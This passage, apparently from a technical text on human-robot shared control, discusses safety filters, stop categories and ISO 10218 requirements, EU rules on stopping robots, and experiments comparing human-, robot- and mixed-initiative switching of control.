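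For an arm approaching a stationary hand, the simple controller is the brake. The monitor has to switch when the distance d falls below

vΔt + v²/(2a)

where v is the arm's speed and a is its braking deceleration. The first term is the distance it covers in one more cycle, and the second is its braking distance. The table uses a cycle of 10 ms and a deceleration of 50 cm/s², and compares the result with the five-state machine's rule of braking half a second before a predicted collision.

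| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance left when the half-second rule brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm/s | 1.1 cm | 5 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 6.5 cm | 12.5 cm |
| 49 cm/s | 24.5 cm | 24.5 cm |
| 100 cm/s | 101 cm | 50 cm |

The half-second rule gives a slow arm more stopping distance than it needs but fails above 49 cm/s, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 cm/s, the exact rule would trigger fewer unnecessary overrides, but it would fail if a camera misjudged the distance by 2 cm.

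A moving hand makes the problem much harder. The arm needs 0.21 s to stop from 10 cm/s. In that time, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, a speed machine-safety standards commonly assume, covers about 34 cm. To guarantee that the arm stops before any contact, the monitor would have to brake whenever a person came within about 35 cm, so the arm could hardly work at a shared table. A designer can instead allow some contact and limit its force.

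### Altering the command as little as possible

Switching to a brake discards the operator's whole command, including the harmless part. If she is steering the robot diagonally past a hand, only the component of her command that points towards the hand is dangerous. Control barrier functions, which Aaron Ames and colleagues developed in the 2010s, let a safety filter remove only that component.

The designer defines a function h(x) of the system's state x that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. In each cycle the filter receives a command u_cmd and solves

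minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ·h(x)

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command, and γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h can fall quickly, but at the boundary it cannot fall, so a system that starts out safe stays safe.

To keep the arm at least 2 cm from a stationary hand, let h = d − 2, with d in centimetres. Approaching at speed v makes h fall at v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 2). With γ = 2 per second, a command of 10 cm/s towards the hand changes as follows:

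| Distance to the hand | Highest permitted approach speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 20 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| 7 cm | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 6 cm/s | 6 cm/s |
| 3 cm | 2 cm/s | 2 cm/s |
| 2 cm | 0 cm/s | 0 cm/s |

Commands that move the arm sideways or away from the hand pass through unchanged. The arm must slow down as fast as the limit shrinks, which takes a deceleration of γv. At 25 cm/s that is 50 cm/s², the arm's maximum deceleration. A faster arm needs a smaller γ, or a definition of h that includes the braking distance.

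The guarantee depends on how accurately the camera measures the distance d. If the camera overestimates d by 3 cm, the arm touches the hand while h is still positive.

The filter also makes the arm less predictable for the operator. A lamp and a tone can mark a switch, which happens at one moment, but a filter may gradually slow the arm from 10 to 2 cm/s while she holds the stick still. She could reasonably conclude that the arm is faulty and push harder. In the five-state machine, the filter could run inside human control and robot assist, since an authority state already includes the limits on commands. A signal could come on whenever the filter removed more than, say, a fifth of her command. Safety override would then be needed only when limiting wasn't enough, for example when the hand moved towards the arm.

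### Three categories of stop

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways of stopping a machine.

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power at once and stops through its brakes or friction | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then lose power | Off |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and hold it there | On |

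Eide and Holt (2026) emphasise in *ARC-2* that the stop category should be chosen through a risk assessment rather than by default. Category 0 still works when the motor controller has failed, but nothing steers the machine while it slows down. Category 2 allows a quick restart but relies on the controller to keep the machine still.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows stop categories 0 and 1 but not 2. This makes sense because the person pressing the button can't know whether the controller caused the problem.

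### What ISO 10218 asks of each state

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the installation around it. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, and the 2025 edition requires more than 20.

Three of them stop the robot. A person who sees danger uses the emergency stop, which ends every hazardous function of the machine. A device such as a laser scanner or a gate switch triggers a protective stop automatically. A normal stop, new in this edition, stops the robot safely at the end of a shift or a job, for instance without dropping the load. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the normal stop is partly meant to reduce misuse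 of the emergency stop. The five-state machine has only one stop button, so its operator would have to use the emergency stop even for routine breaks.

The standard sets how reliable each safety function must be. At performance level d (PL d), the probability of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the function unable to act, is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At PL c, it is between one and three in a million per hour. The 2011 edition generally required PL d for all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, the new Part 2 gives each function its own default level, which a designer can change after a more thorough risk assessment.

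The default for a protective stop is PL d, and for an emergency stop it is the lower PL c. In a factory with 1,000 robots each running 4,000 hours a year, that means at most about 4 dangerous failures of protective stops a year, and 4 to 12 of emergency stops. The emergency stop has a lower level because it is a backup. It works only if someone is watching and reacts in time, so the standard relies mainly on functions that don't need a person. ISO 13850 likewise does not allow an emergency stop to replace other safeguards.

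An enabling device is a hand-held, three-position switch that protects a person who has to work close to a powered robot, for example to program it. The robot can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder triggers a protective stop, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. Part 2 also requires a reduced-speed function with a limit of at most 250 mm/s. The arm on the table, at 100 mm/s, is well below that.

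A reset clears the condition that holds the robot still, and a separate restart sets it moving. Under ISO 13850, releasing the emergency-stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. The "restart button" in the five-state machine only resets the arm by these definitions, because the arm doesn't move until the operator pushes the stick.

The emergency-stop button must also stay engaged until someone releases it by hand. This would partly fix the fault that model checking exposed, in which the controller lost a colleague's button press because it came in the same cycle as a restart. The button would still be engaged in the next cycle, so a controller that read its position would stop the arm then.

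ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* includes most of the functions in the next table. The standard doesn't use the five states, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Function | Purpose | State it mainly constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of control | While one control station is in charge, no other source can start motion | Human control |
| Enabling function | Motion near a person depends on her continuous consent | Human control |
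| Hand-guided control | A person leads the arm by hand within set limits | Human control |
| Power and force limiting | Contact with a person stays below limits for force and pressure | Human control and robot assist |
| Monitored standstill | A stationary robot with its power on must not move | Clarification |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot slows or stops before a person gets too close | Safety override |
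| Protective stop | A device ends hazardous motion | Safety override; stop after a lost signal |
| Emergency stop | A person ends all hazardous functions | Stop, from every other state |
| Restart interlock and reset | Motion can't resume without a deliberate action | The way out of stop |

The table has no separate row for robot assist. The standard limits how fast the arm may move and how hard it may press, but not how much of its motion may come from software, so a cap such as α ≤ 0.5 is the designer's decision.

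Part 1 also excludes medical and healthcare robots, consumer products, and service robots that the public can reach. It therefore does not cover BUDD-e or the wheelchair arm EDAN. Eide and Holt point to another standard, ISO 13482, for personal care robots.

### When cutting power is dangerous

All three stop categories are based on the assumption that a stationary robot is safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use learned software, rejects this as a general rule, because an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone.

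A held load is the easier case. When power fails, brakes can lock an arm's joints, but a magnetic gripper may drop its load. The EU's Machinery Directive already requires that a power failure not cause a held workpiece to fall. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of ISO 10218-1, has a table that matches the Directive's section on power failure with the standard's clauses on holding position and on power loss. A spring-closed gripper that needs power to open solves most of the problem mechanically.

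A spring cannot hold a humanoid robot upright, so the robot falls under a category 0 stop. Under category 1, it falls when the controlled phase ends unless it has already sat or knelt down. Under category 2, it stays upright only while its software keeps working, and that software may be what someone is trying to stop.

Such a fall can be dangerous. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes 4NE1, an 80 kg two-legged robot made by the German company Neura Robotics. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by 0.8 m releases about 630 J, roughly 16 times its kinetic energy when walking at 1 m/s. According to Neura's founder, a 4NE1 that detects a fault such as an unresponsive knee tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. That would keep the fall within a smaller area, but a person kneeling at the robot's feet would still be in danger.

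No published ISO safety standard covers these robots in industry. BSI, the British standards body, explained in its notice for a new project that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that actively balance, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial settings. The new standard will be ISO 25785-1, which ISO lists as a committee draft under review, a stage at which much can still change. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (*"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved and that publication is planned for around May 2028. Companies are already putting humanoids into factories, in at least one case behind a plexiglass barrier.

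The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It excludes any robot whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. The states in a robot's authority-state machine therefore affect whether the standard applies. A humanoid that works only in human control would be excluded, but adding a state in which software helps steer its travel would bring it within scope.

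The five-state machine would need changes too. The arm brakes when it enters stop, and nobody commands it. A humanoid needs a few seconds of competent control to sit down, so pressing the button would have to trigger a safety override that lowers the robot before it enters stop. Pressing the button again must not interrupt that movement. In Simplex terms, the simple verified controller would have to sit the robot down instead of braking, which is much harder to verify. Sitting down also requires power. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that robots keep enough energy in reserve for a safe recovery, and that functions such as balance and load support keep working when the network fails.

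### Withdrawing authority without stopping

Eide and Holt's main example is a robot that is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair when it loses its authorisation to operate. Stopping halfway could injure the patient. They therefore propose treating the withdrawal of authority and the physical stop as separate decisions, and set out a graduated sequence:

1. The robot loses its full authorisation and switches to a restricted fallback mode.
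2. It reduces its speed and autonomy to the minimum that the task needs.
3. It completes the current action as far as a safe intermediate state, such as the patient lying supported.
4. It asks a qualified operator to take over, and reports its state and what triggered the request.
5. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop.
6. A serious breach, such as a collision or excessive force, may require an immediate category 0 stop, whatever the task.

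In the five-state machine, a lost signal takes authority from the operator, brakes the arm and latches the stop all at once. Combining these steps is simpler and probably better for an arm above a table. An arm holding a patient would need at least one more state, in which it could not start anything new but could still finish lowering her.

The last step of the proposal fits poorly with its purpose, because excessive force is quite likely during a patient transfer and a category 0 stop would cut power in the middle of the lift. Eide and Holt write that excessive force "may" require the stop, so a designer could decide against it, but they don't explain how to decide.

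Their proposal also makes it easier to take authority away than to extend it, because authority contracts automatically once the evidence passes a threshold but expands only with a person's approval. The five-state machine is similar in that the arm can stop by itself but never leaves the stop state by itself.

ARC-2 is a preprint from a company, Wybe Labs. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have no data from real or simulated robots and give no time limits for the steps. They also leave open whether withdrawing authority counts as a safety function, which would need its own performance level. This matters because software that can disable a robot in mid-lift is itself a hazard if it acts by mistake.

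### What European law asks

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Eide and Holt read this as requiring a safe halt, not unconditional immediate deactivation. On that reading, a humanoid complies if it sits down before losing power, but not if it topples over when someone presses the button.

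These duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Which date applies to a particular robot, if either does, depends on its use and classification.

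The Machinery Directive requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, to trigger safeguarding movements. Sitting a humanoid down could count as such a movement. On 7 September 2026, the European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised under the Directive. According to IBF Solutions, manufacturers who follow harmonised standards can presume that they meet the legal requirements those standards cover.

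The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027 and keeps its rules on emergency stops. It adds requirements for autonomous mobile machines. A remote supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop such a machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The Regulation presumably limits the supervisor's authority because someone watching from a distance may not see enough to do more safely.

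### Transfer and safe mode in published requirements

The taxonomy by Mavridou and colleagues shows how much attention designers and standards bodies give to these moments. They sorted their 361 requirements into 21 subcategories, then tested the scheme on another 448 from 19 sources in fields such as healthcare, defence and emergency response. Of these, 412 (92%) fit an existing subcategory.

If a transfer of control from robot to human fails, the robot must stay in a safe state and alert the operator. Under a NASA requirement for safe mode, a robot that exceeds its safety threshold must either take protective action, such as stopping or avoiding the hazard, or ask the operator to take control safely. A robot can therefore meet the requirement with a request alone, which does not protect anyone if the operator is looking elsewhere. The five-state machine, by contrast, always brakes first.

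Mavridou and colleagues also divide failure handling between the robot and a human. The robot detects the problem, the human usually chooses the response, and both carry it out. The robot therefore has to report what has failed and how badly, because a general fault message gives the human little basis for choosing.

Few of the requirements deal with failure, restart or override, and they are even scarcer in the second set.

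| Subject | Among the first 361 | Among the further 448 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot safe mode | 18 | 8 |
| Staying in a safe state | 10 | 7 |
| Override and shut-down | 11 | 4 |
| Recovery from failure | 11 | 1 |
| Starting and restarting | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 54 (15%) | 23 (5%) |

Mavridou and colleagues conclude that the gap in specifications is real, but part of the difference probably comes from the sources. The first set draws on several ISO, NASA and US aviation standards, while the second includes nine papers from a research conference on human-robot interaction, where restart rules are an unusual topic. Based on the numbers, designers of human-robot interaction generally seem to leave stopping to safety engineers. If so, nobody may be responsible for what the operator sees and does when an override ends.

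### May a person overrule the override?

Designers disagree about whether an operator should be allowed to cancel a safety override and keep the robot moving. One collected requirement, from the US research organisation MITRE, would let the operator override the automation and take partial or full manual control. Mavridou and colleagues say human override is essential for meeting legal and ethical requirements. Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act also requires that overseers can disregard or reverse a high-risk system's output, although a simple collision brake may contain no AI.

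False alarms from sensors are one practical reason to let an operator overrule an automatic stop. Another is that braking can be the wrong response to a real danger, for example if the arm has stopped in the path of a falling shelf. An operator who has to answer for the outcome can also fairly ask for the authority to affect it.

Apart from the operator's reaction time, the argument against letting her overrule the brake is that someone else may bear the risk. If her colleague's hand is in the way on the shared table, she is accepting a risk on his behalf, perhaps without having seen him. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that protection against force and collisions should be independent of the robot's task software, which should not be able to override it directly. The survey applies this to software, but a hurried operator can be just as wrong. Aviation has examples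 on both sides. Automatic ground-collision avoidance has saved pilots who could no longer fly, but software on the 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor.

Frequent false alarms make it tempting to let an operator overrule a safety override, but they also make this dangerous. Suppose the arm's override triggers 100 times a month and 98 of these are false alarms. A cancel button would save the operator 98 short delays, but after dozens of false alarms she would probably cancel the two real ones as well. A better sensor would therefore do more good. Designers have to count false alarms to know how common they are, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests dividing the trials in which a robot safely failed its task into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions.

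In industrial practice, a technician who has to work inside a robot's fence can select a manual mode that suspends some of the normal safeguards, but the robot then moves at no more than 250 mm/s and only while she holds the enabling device. The maintenance key suggested for the five-state machine could work the same way, adding some protections when it suspends others. ISO 10218-1 also has a clause on moving the robot without drive power. This matters if a stopped arm has trapped someone, because rescuers can then move its joints without using its software.

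The arm on the table can stay still until someone fetches the key. A robot holding a patient halfway between a bed and a wheelchair can't stay still that long, so someone beside it has to be able to lower the patient even while a sensor reports an obstacle.

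## Experiments on who may start a change of control

The rules for safety override and stop determine who commands the robot in an emergency. For ordinary work, experiments have compared three rules for who may start a change of control. Only the operator can change the mode under human-initiative switching, only the software can under robot-initiative switching, and either can under mixed-initiative switching.

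Switching in the five-state machine is mixed-initiative when the operator allows the software to start robot assist, and close to human-initiative otherwise.

### A maze, sensor noise and mental rotation

A fair comparison needs some moments when the robot drives badly and others when the human does. Otherwise, the best policy is to pick the better driver and never switch. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, built such a test at the University of Birmingham. Participants took a small wheeled robot through a simulated 11 by 13.5 m maze and back, seeing only its camera picture and a map. The robot had two levels of autonomy: teleoperation, in which participants drove it with a joystick, and autonomy, in which they clicked on a destination and the robot found its own way there.

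In one stretch of the maze, the researchers added random noise to the laser scanner that the robot used to locate itself and avoid obstacles. In another, they showed the operator ten cards, each picturing two three-dimensional objects, and asked whether the two were the same object rotated or mirror images. This task left the operator little attention for driving. The robot went through each stretch twice, on the way out and on the way back. It would make sense for the robot to drive during the card task and the operator to drive through the noise.

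The group had earlier used a real maze, but daylight and battery charge varied between participants, which made the runs hard to compare. In the simulated version, 24 people took part and 23 produced usable data. Each first had to pass a training course without a collision, then completed one run with the joystick only, one with autonomy only and one in which they could switch between the two whenever they liked. The software could not yet start a switch itself. The group's later work reports that free switching could outperform both fixed modes in various circumstances.

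### How the software detects trouble

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, added a program that could. It runs a second route planner in the background, which works only from the stored map and calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination. The program compares that ideal speed with the robot's actual speed and smooths the difference over time:

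e = s_ideal − s_robot

E_new = 0.06·e + 0.94·E_old

Here e is the current error and E is the smoothed error. The researchers replayed the earlier runs and chose the 0.06 and a threshold for E that best reproduced the moments when people had switched. The threshold was 0.07 m/s.

The largest possible e is 0.1 m/s, because the planner never commands a bigger change of speed than that at once. If the robot stands still when it should be moving, E after n updates is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ), which passes 0.07 at the 20th update. Because of the cap, an operator who drives steadily at 0.2 m/s when the planner's target is 0.4 m/s also seems to score as badly as one who has abandoned the robot.

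In a pilot trial, a program that switched modes whenever E passed the threshold switched far too often. Its replacement uses fuzzy logic, which sorts the error into overlapping bands labelled small, medium and large. The new program changes the mode only if the error is large and the robot isn't reversing, since a driver who reverses is probably freeing a stuck robot. It announces each change with a spoken message, an on-screen notice and an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning.

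The error measures progress towards the last destination the operator clicked on. Suppose she clicked on the far end of a corridor but stops at an open door to read a hazard sign. The robot's speed is zero, e is 0.1 and E starts to climb. The numbers would be the same if she had let go of the joystick to look at the cards. In that case, switching to autonomy would get the robot moving again, but here it would drive the robot away from the sign she is reading.

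Obstacles missing from the map cause a similar problem. If a box half blocks a doorway, the planner still predicts that the robot will go through at normal speed, so an operator who edges past the box carefully appears to be failing.

### Mixed initiative in simulation

Seven months after the first maze experiment, 16 of its participants came back. Each drove the same simulated maze once under robot-initiative switching and once under mixed-initiative switching. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin compared these runs with the participants' earlier runs under human-initiative switching.

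| Average per run | Only the human may switch | Only the robot may switch | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Time for a set of ten cards | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Changes of mode | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed initiative was 11% faster than human initiative, and the cards took no longer than the 34 s people needed when they weren't driving. Collisions did not differ significantly. In informal conversations, most participants said they trusted the program to take over if necessary.

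Part of the gain over human initiative is probably due to practice. The human-initiative runs all came first, so participants already knew the maze, the robot and the cards when they began the others. The program also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes in an average mixed-initiative run, and none for 4 of the 16 people. If it were responsible for the whole 44 s, each of its interventions would have saved about 34 s. That seems too much, although it is possible, because an operator who knows that the robot will rescue itself can concentrate on the cards. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023), which follows up this work, says that experimenters frequently overlook learning and training, even though both affect performance.

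The comparison between the two later conditions is more reliable because the researchers varied their order. Letting both the operator and the robot switch, rather than the robot alone, saved another 18 s but raised the operator's workload slightly, presumably because she had to think about when to switch.

The robot-only runs also suggest that people switch more than they need to. About three changes per run were enough to finish in 392 s, while the same people made ten when they could decide to switch themselves. People who switched often under human initiative also did so under mixed initiative (correlation 0.85), so the number of changes seems to depend partly on personal habit.

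### Conflict for control on a physical robot

The second experiment used a real robot in a corridor, two offices and an open area of a university building. The 12 participants, 8 of whom had taken part before, searched for victims and hazard signs. A stuffed meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After searching each area, participants had to sketch their findings on a floor plan, as rescue operators do for their teams. A box that wasn't on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and the radio link was weak in one office. This time each person tried joystick control only, human initiative and mixed initiative, in varied order.

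| Average per run | Joystick only | Only the human may switch | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of mode | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Human initiative was clearly faster than the joystick alone. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. With 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

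Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result mainly to conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a sign to read it, or struggled to get past the box. The program registered this as a drop in performance and switched to autonomy, and operators switched back if they hadn't finished. Participants said the program was sometimes intrusive and kept them from driving freely. Some thought it redundant because they could easily press a button themselves.

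The numbers fit this account. The program started 3.4 changes per run, and the operators made about 2.6 more than they had under human initiative, roughly what one would expect if they had reversed most of the program's changes. Runs in which the program intervened more often also took longer, with a correlation of 0.68. The experiment can't show whether the conflicts slowed the operators down or the program intervened more often for people who were already slow.

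After each change, the program had to wait a couple of seconds before it could start another. This didn't prevent the conflicts, since reading a sign or passing a box takes longer than that. A longer wait would have given the operator more time, but it would also have delayed help for someone who had turned away to sketch.

The five-state machine breaks this loop by switching permission off when the operator reclaims control. It would have let her read the sign without interruption. But if she had then started sketching without pressing the assist button, the robot would have stayed standing in the corridor, a situation the Birmingham program handles well.

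### Adding the operator's attention and intent

The software needs information about the operator as well as the robot to tell whether the operator is exploring or absent. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) adds two sources of this information to the program. A webcam tracks the angle of the operator's head to estimate whether she is facing the screen. A second module estimates where she is driving the robot from its direction and its distance from each possible goal, and counts her as exploring if she seems to be driving toward an object of interest.

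The new program, HierEMICS, works through a ranked list and follows the first rule that applies.

| Rank | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator facing away, robot driving itself | No change |
| 2 | Operator facing away, joystick mode, robot moving | Robot takes over |
| 3 | Operator facing away, joystick mode, not exploring | Robot takes over |
| 4 | Joystick mode, exploring | No change |
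| 5 | Error small or medium | No change |
| 6 | Error large, not reversing | Switch to the other mode |
| 7 | Error large, reversing | No change |

The last three rules make up the old program. Rule 4 protects an operator who has stopped to read a sign. Rule 1 adds a basic readiness check to the handover by keeping the program from giving control to someone who isn't looking.

The ranking has some odd consequences. If the robot gets stuck while the operator is facing away, rule 1 leaves it stuck, because a system with only two modes cannot call her or wait safely. Rule 2 also outranks rule 7, so an operator who turns her head while backing the robot out of a corner could lose control halfway through.

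Panagopoulos and colleagues tested HierEMICS in a simulated disaster site with 13 participants (11 men, average age 27). Each participant explored two areas of interest with the old program and with HierEMICS, in varied order, while also doing mental rotation tasks.

| Average per run | Old program | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
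| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Changes of mode | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Changes started by the program | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |
| Workload score | 43.7 | 40.0 |

The differences in time and workload were not statistically significant, but all the others were. The paper prints p = 0.23 for collisions, but the test statistic, Z = −2.266, corresponds to p = 0.023, so the printed value is almost certainly missing a zero. The participants had 16 collisions in total with the old program and 3 with HierEMICS. Several of them blamed their collisions on the conflicts, which makes sense in a narrow space where the driver keeps changing.

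HierEMICS started about 6 fewer changes of control per run than the old program, and the operators also made about 6 fewer. This suggests that the operators had been making one extra change to undo each unwanted takeover.

These results show that mixed initiative can also fail in simulation, since the old program caused about ten conflicts per run in this simulator. The important difference between the earlier simulated experiment, where mixed initiative worked, and the one on real robots, where it failed, was probably the freedom to explore, which the original maze did not offer.

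The comparison favors HierEMICS in some ways. The task was mostly exploration, the known weakness of the old program, and HierEMICS had prior knowledge of the area. The paper doesn't say whether the experimenters who counted conflicts knew which program was running, although the participants' own counts are similar. HierEMICS still produced a conflict about once a minute. The experiment also had no human-initiative condition, so it is unclear whether HierEMICS would outperform a plain button, which had given the fastest average time on the physical robot.

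Head angle is also a weak sign of attention. In the battery-failure experiment at ISAE, the operators who missed the robot's change of mode were staring at the screen the whole time, so a webcam would have classed them as available.

### Consent and negotiation

Another remedy is to stop either party from switching control alone. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe a scheme by Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2017) for manufacturing in confined spaces, in which one party proposes a trade of control and the other must agree before it happens. Flip-Team's model requires the same consent when control passes from the human to the robot.

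Requiring the operator's consent would have prevented the conflicts over hazard signs, since she could have refused. But the robot also needs a rule for when she doesn't reply. If it treats silence as refusal, it stands idle whenever she is busy with the cards, and the main benefit of robot-initiative switching disappears. If it treats silence as agreement, it takes over when she is concentrating too hard on a sign to answer. In the five-state machine, the operator avoids this problem by giving consent in advance through the permission setting, but her consent may be out of date by the time the software uses it.

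Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues (2022) instead let the human and the software negotiate using a time-based concession strategy, in which each side starts by holding out for its preferred outcome and gives way as time passes. In an invented example, the software tries to take over and will hold out for 3 s, while the operator holds the stick firmly and would hold out for 10 s. The software gives way first, so the operator keeps control. If the operator has let go of the stick, the software meets no opposition and takes over at once. A designer could make the software hold out for longer in an emergency.

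In principle, negotiation therefore handles both the busy operator and the exploring one. But the outcome depends on the concession times, which somebody has to choose. An operator who doesn't know how long the software will wait before conceding can't predict who will get control, and she may have to spend those seconds contesting it while the robot approaches a wall.

Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software should also explain why it is initiating a switch. An older experiment, reported in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005), offers some indirect support. It used a robot at Idaho National Laboratory that blocked movements towards obstacles and made the joystick vibrate if the operator kept pushing that way. Sixty-four visitors to a science centre explored an arena for three minutes, half with video and half with a three-dimensional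 map of what the robot had detected. People with the map triggered 11.0 vibrations on average, compared with 14.3 for those with video, and explored about as much of the arena. Seeing the obstacle that the robot was reacting to apparently prevented about a quarter of these conflicts between operator and robot.

The Idaho group had also seen conflict over control well before the Birmingham experiments. In a preliminary trial, the robot started a manoeuvre to free itself whenever it got stuck. Some participants found this confusing, and video recordings showed them fighting the robot for control. The designers changed the software so that the robot requested permission first.

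### When a robot's initiative helps

In the other two Idaho experiments, each participant used only one of the robot's four modes. The experiments are sometimes cited in favour of mixed initiative, but they did not test who should start a change of control. In "safe" mode, the operator drove and the robot prevented collisions. In "shared" mode, the robot drove and the operator could redirect it with the joystick.

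In the first experiment, 107 science-fair visitors, with an average age of 14, had 60 s to find five objects. They found 2.87 on average in shared mode and 2.35 in safe mode. In the third, 120 volunteers, mostly high-school students, worked in teams of six to locate three mannequins. Teams in shared mode took 467 s, compared with 641 s in safe mode, and made a third fewer navigational errors. The samples are large for this field, although the third experiment had only 20 teams. The results show that novices did better when the robot did most of the driving. Participants couldn't change modes during a task, so whether doing so helps remains untested in these experiments.

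Hardin and Goodrich (2009) compared all three rules in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*. In their experiment, one supervisor worked with 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people in the wilderness. The searchers could sweep large areas quickly or examine a small area closely. Depending on the condition, only the searchers, only the supervisor, or both could choose between these. The supervisor also had to sort the objects the searchers found into clues and rubbish.

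In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the rule made no significant difference to the main task. For the second, with 18 participants, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers down and halved their chance of spotting anything, to make good decisions matter more. Mixed initiative then gave the highest probability of finding a missing person, about 57%, and searchers deciding alone did worst. They covered almost 90% of the ground, but without the supervisor's knowledge of where to look. When only the supervisor could decide, searchers were idle 18% of the time, waiting for instructions.

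Hardin and Goodrich give three conditions for this success. The human and the robots had different strengths, the robots could make progress without waiting for her, and the display made it easy to follow and redirect many of them. The order of events probably mattered too. Searchers went immediately to any area the supervisor gave them and chose for themselves only after finishing it, whereas the Birmingham program could interrupt the operator in the middle of a task. A disagreement over a few of 200 searchers also has little effect, while a disagreement over an operator's only robot affects everything she controls.

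### What the operator stops noticing

The most recent comparison of the rules suggests that designers should be cautious about robot initiative even where it causes no conflict. In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2025) had people guide a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. Either the human or the robot controlled the switch between teleoperation and remote monitoring, in which the operator only watched. Robot-initiative switching made the task more efficient and lowered the workload, as it had in the Birmingham maze, but it reduced operators' situation awareness, their grasp of what was happening around the robot. Human-initiative switching had the opposite effects.

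The study measured perceived awareness by having participants judge their own. People who have been watching passively may misjudge what they know, so testing them with questions about the scene would give stronger evidence. The loss of awareness is still plausible, because an operator who decides when to switch has to keep checking how the robot is doing. If software makes that decision, she no longer has to check, and she may be least prepared when the software gives control back to her.

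*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023) reports an eye-tracking study in which 13 participants sorted objects with a remote arm using three methods. They moved the arm themselves, brought it close and let the robot grasp or place the object (called "shared control" in the paper), or supervised while the robot did everything. When the robot made no mistakes, the three methods took 116, 83 and 44 s on average. The share of time that participants looked at the relevant parts of the screen fell from 71% to 63% to 48%. All but one participant preferred to supervise.

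The researchers then made the robot fail in one, two or three of its six actions. Only the operators could change the mode, and they could take over and correct an error if they noticed it in time. They failed to complete the task correctly in 5 of 78 trials with shared control and 7 of 78 with supervision, so looking at the screen less didn't stop them from catching most errors. But they had just practised this short task and soon learned that the robot made mistakes. Operators whose robot has worked perfectly for a month may react differently.

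When the robot made frequent errors, five of the 13 people preferred manual control, but another five still preferred to supervise. Twelve were more willing to use the robot's help if its errors were easy to correct. Three disliked high autonomy because switching to a lower level to fix an error was tedious. Under human initiative, the choice of mode therefore depends on the effort of switching as well as on who would do the job better. A designer who wants operators to take over from a failing robot should make the reclaim button easy to reach.

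### From two modes to five states

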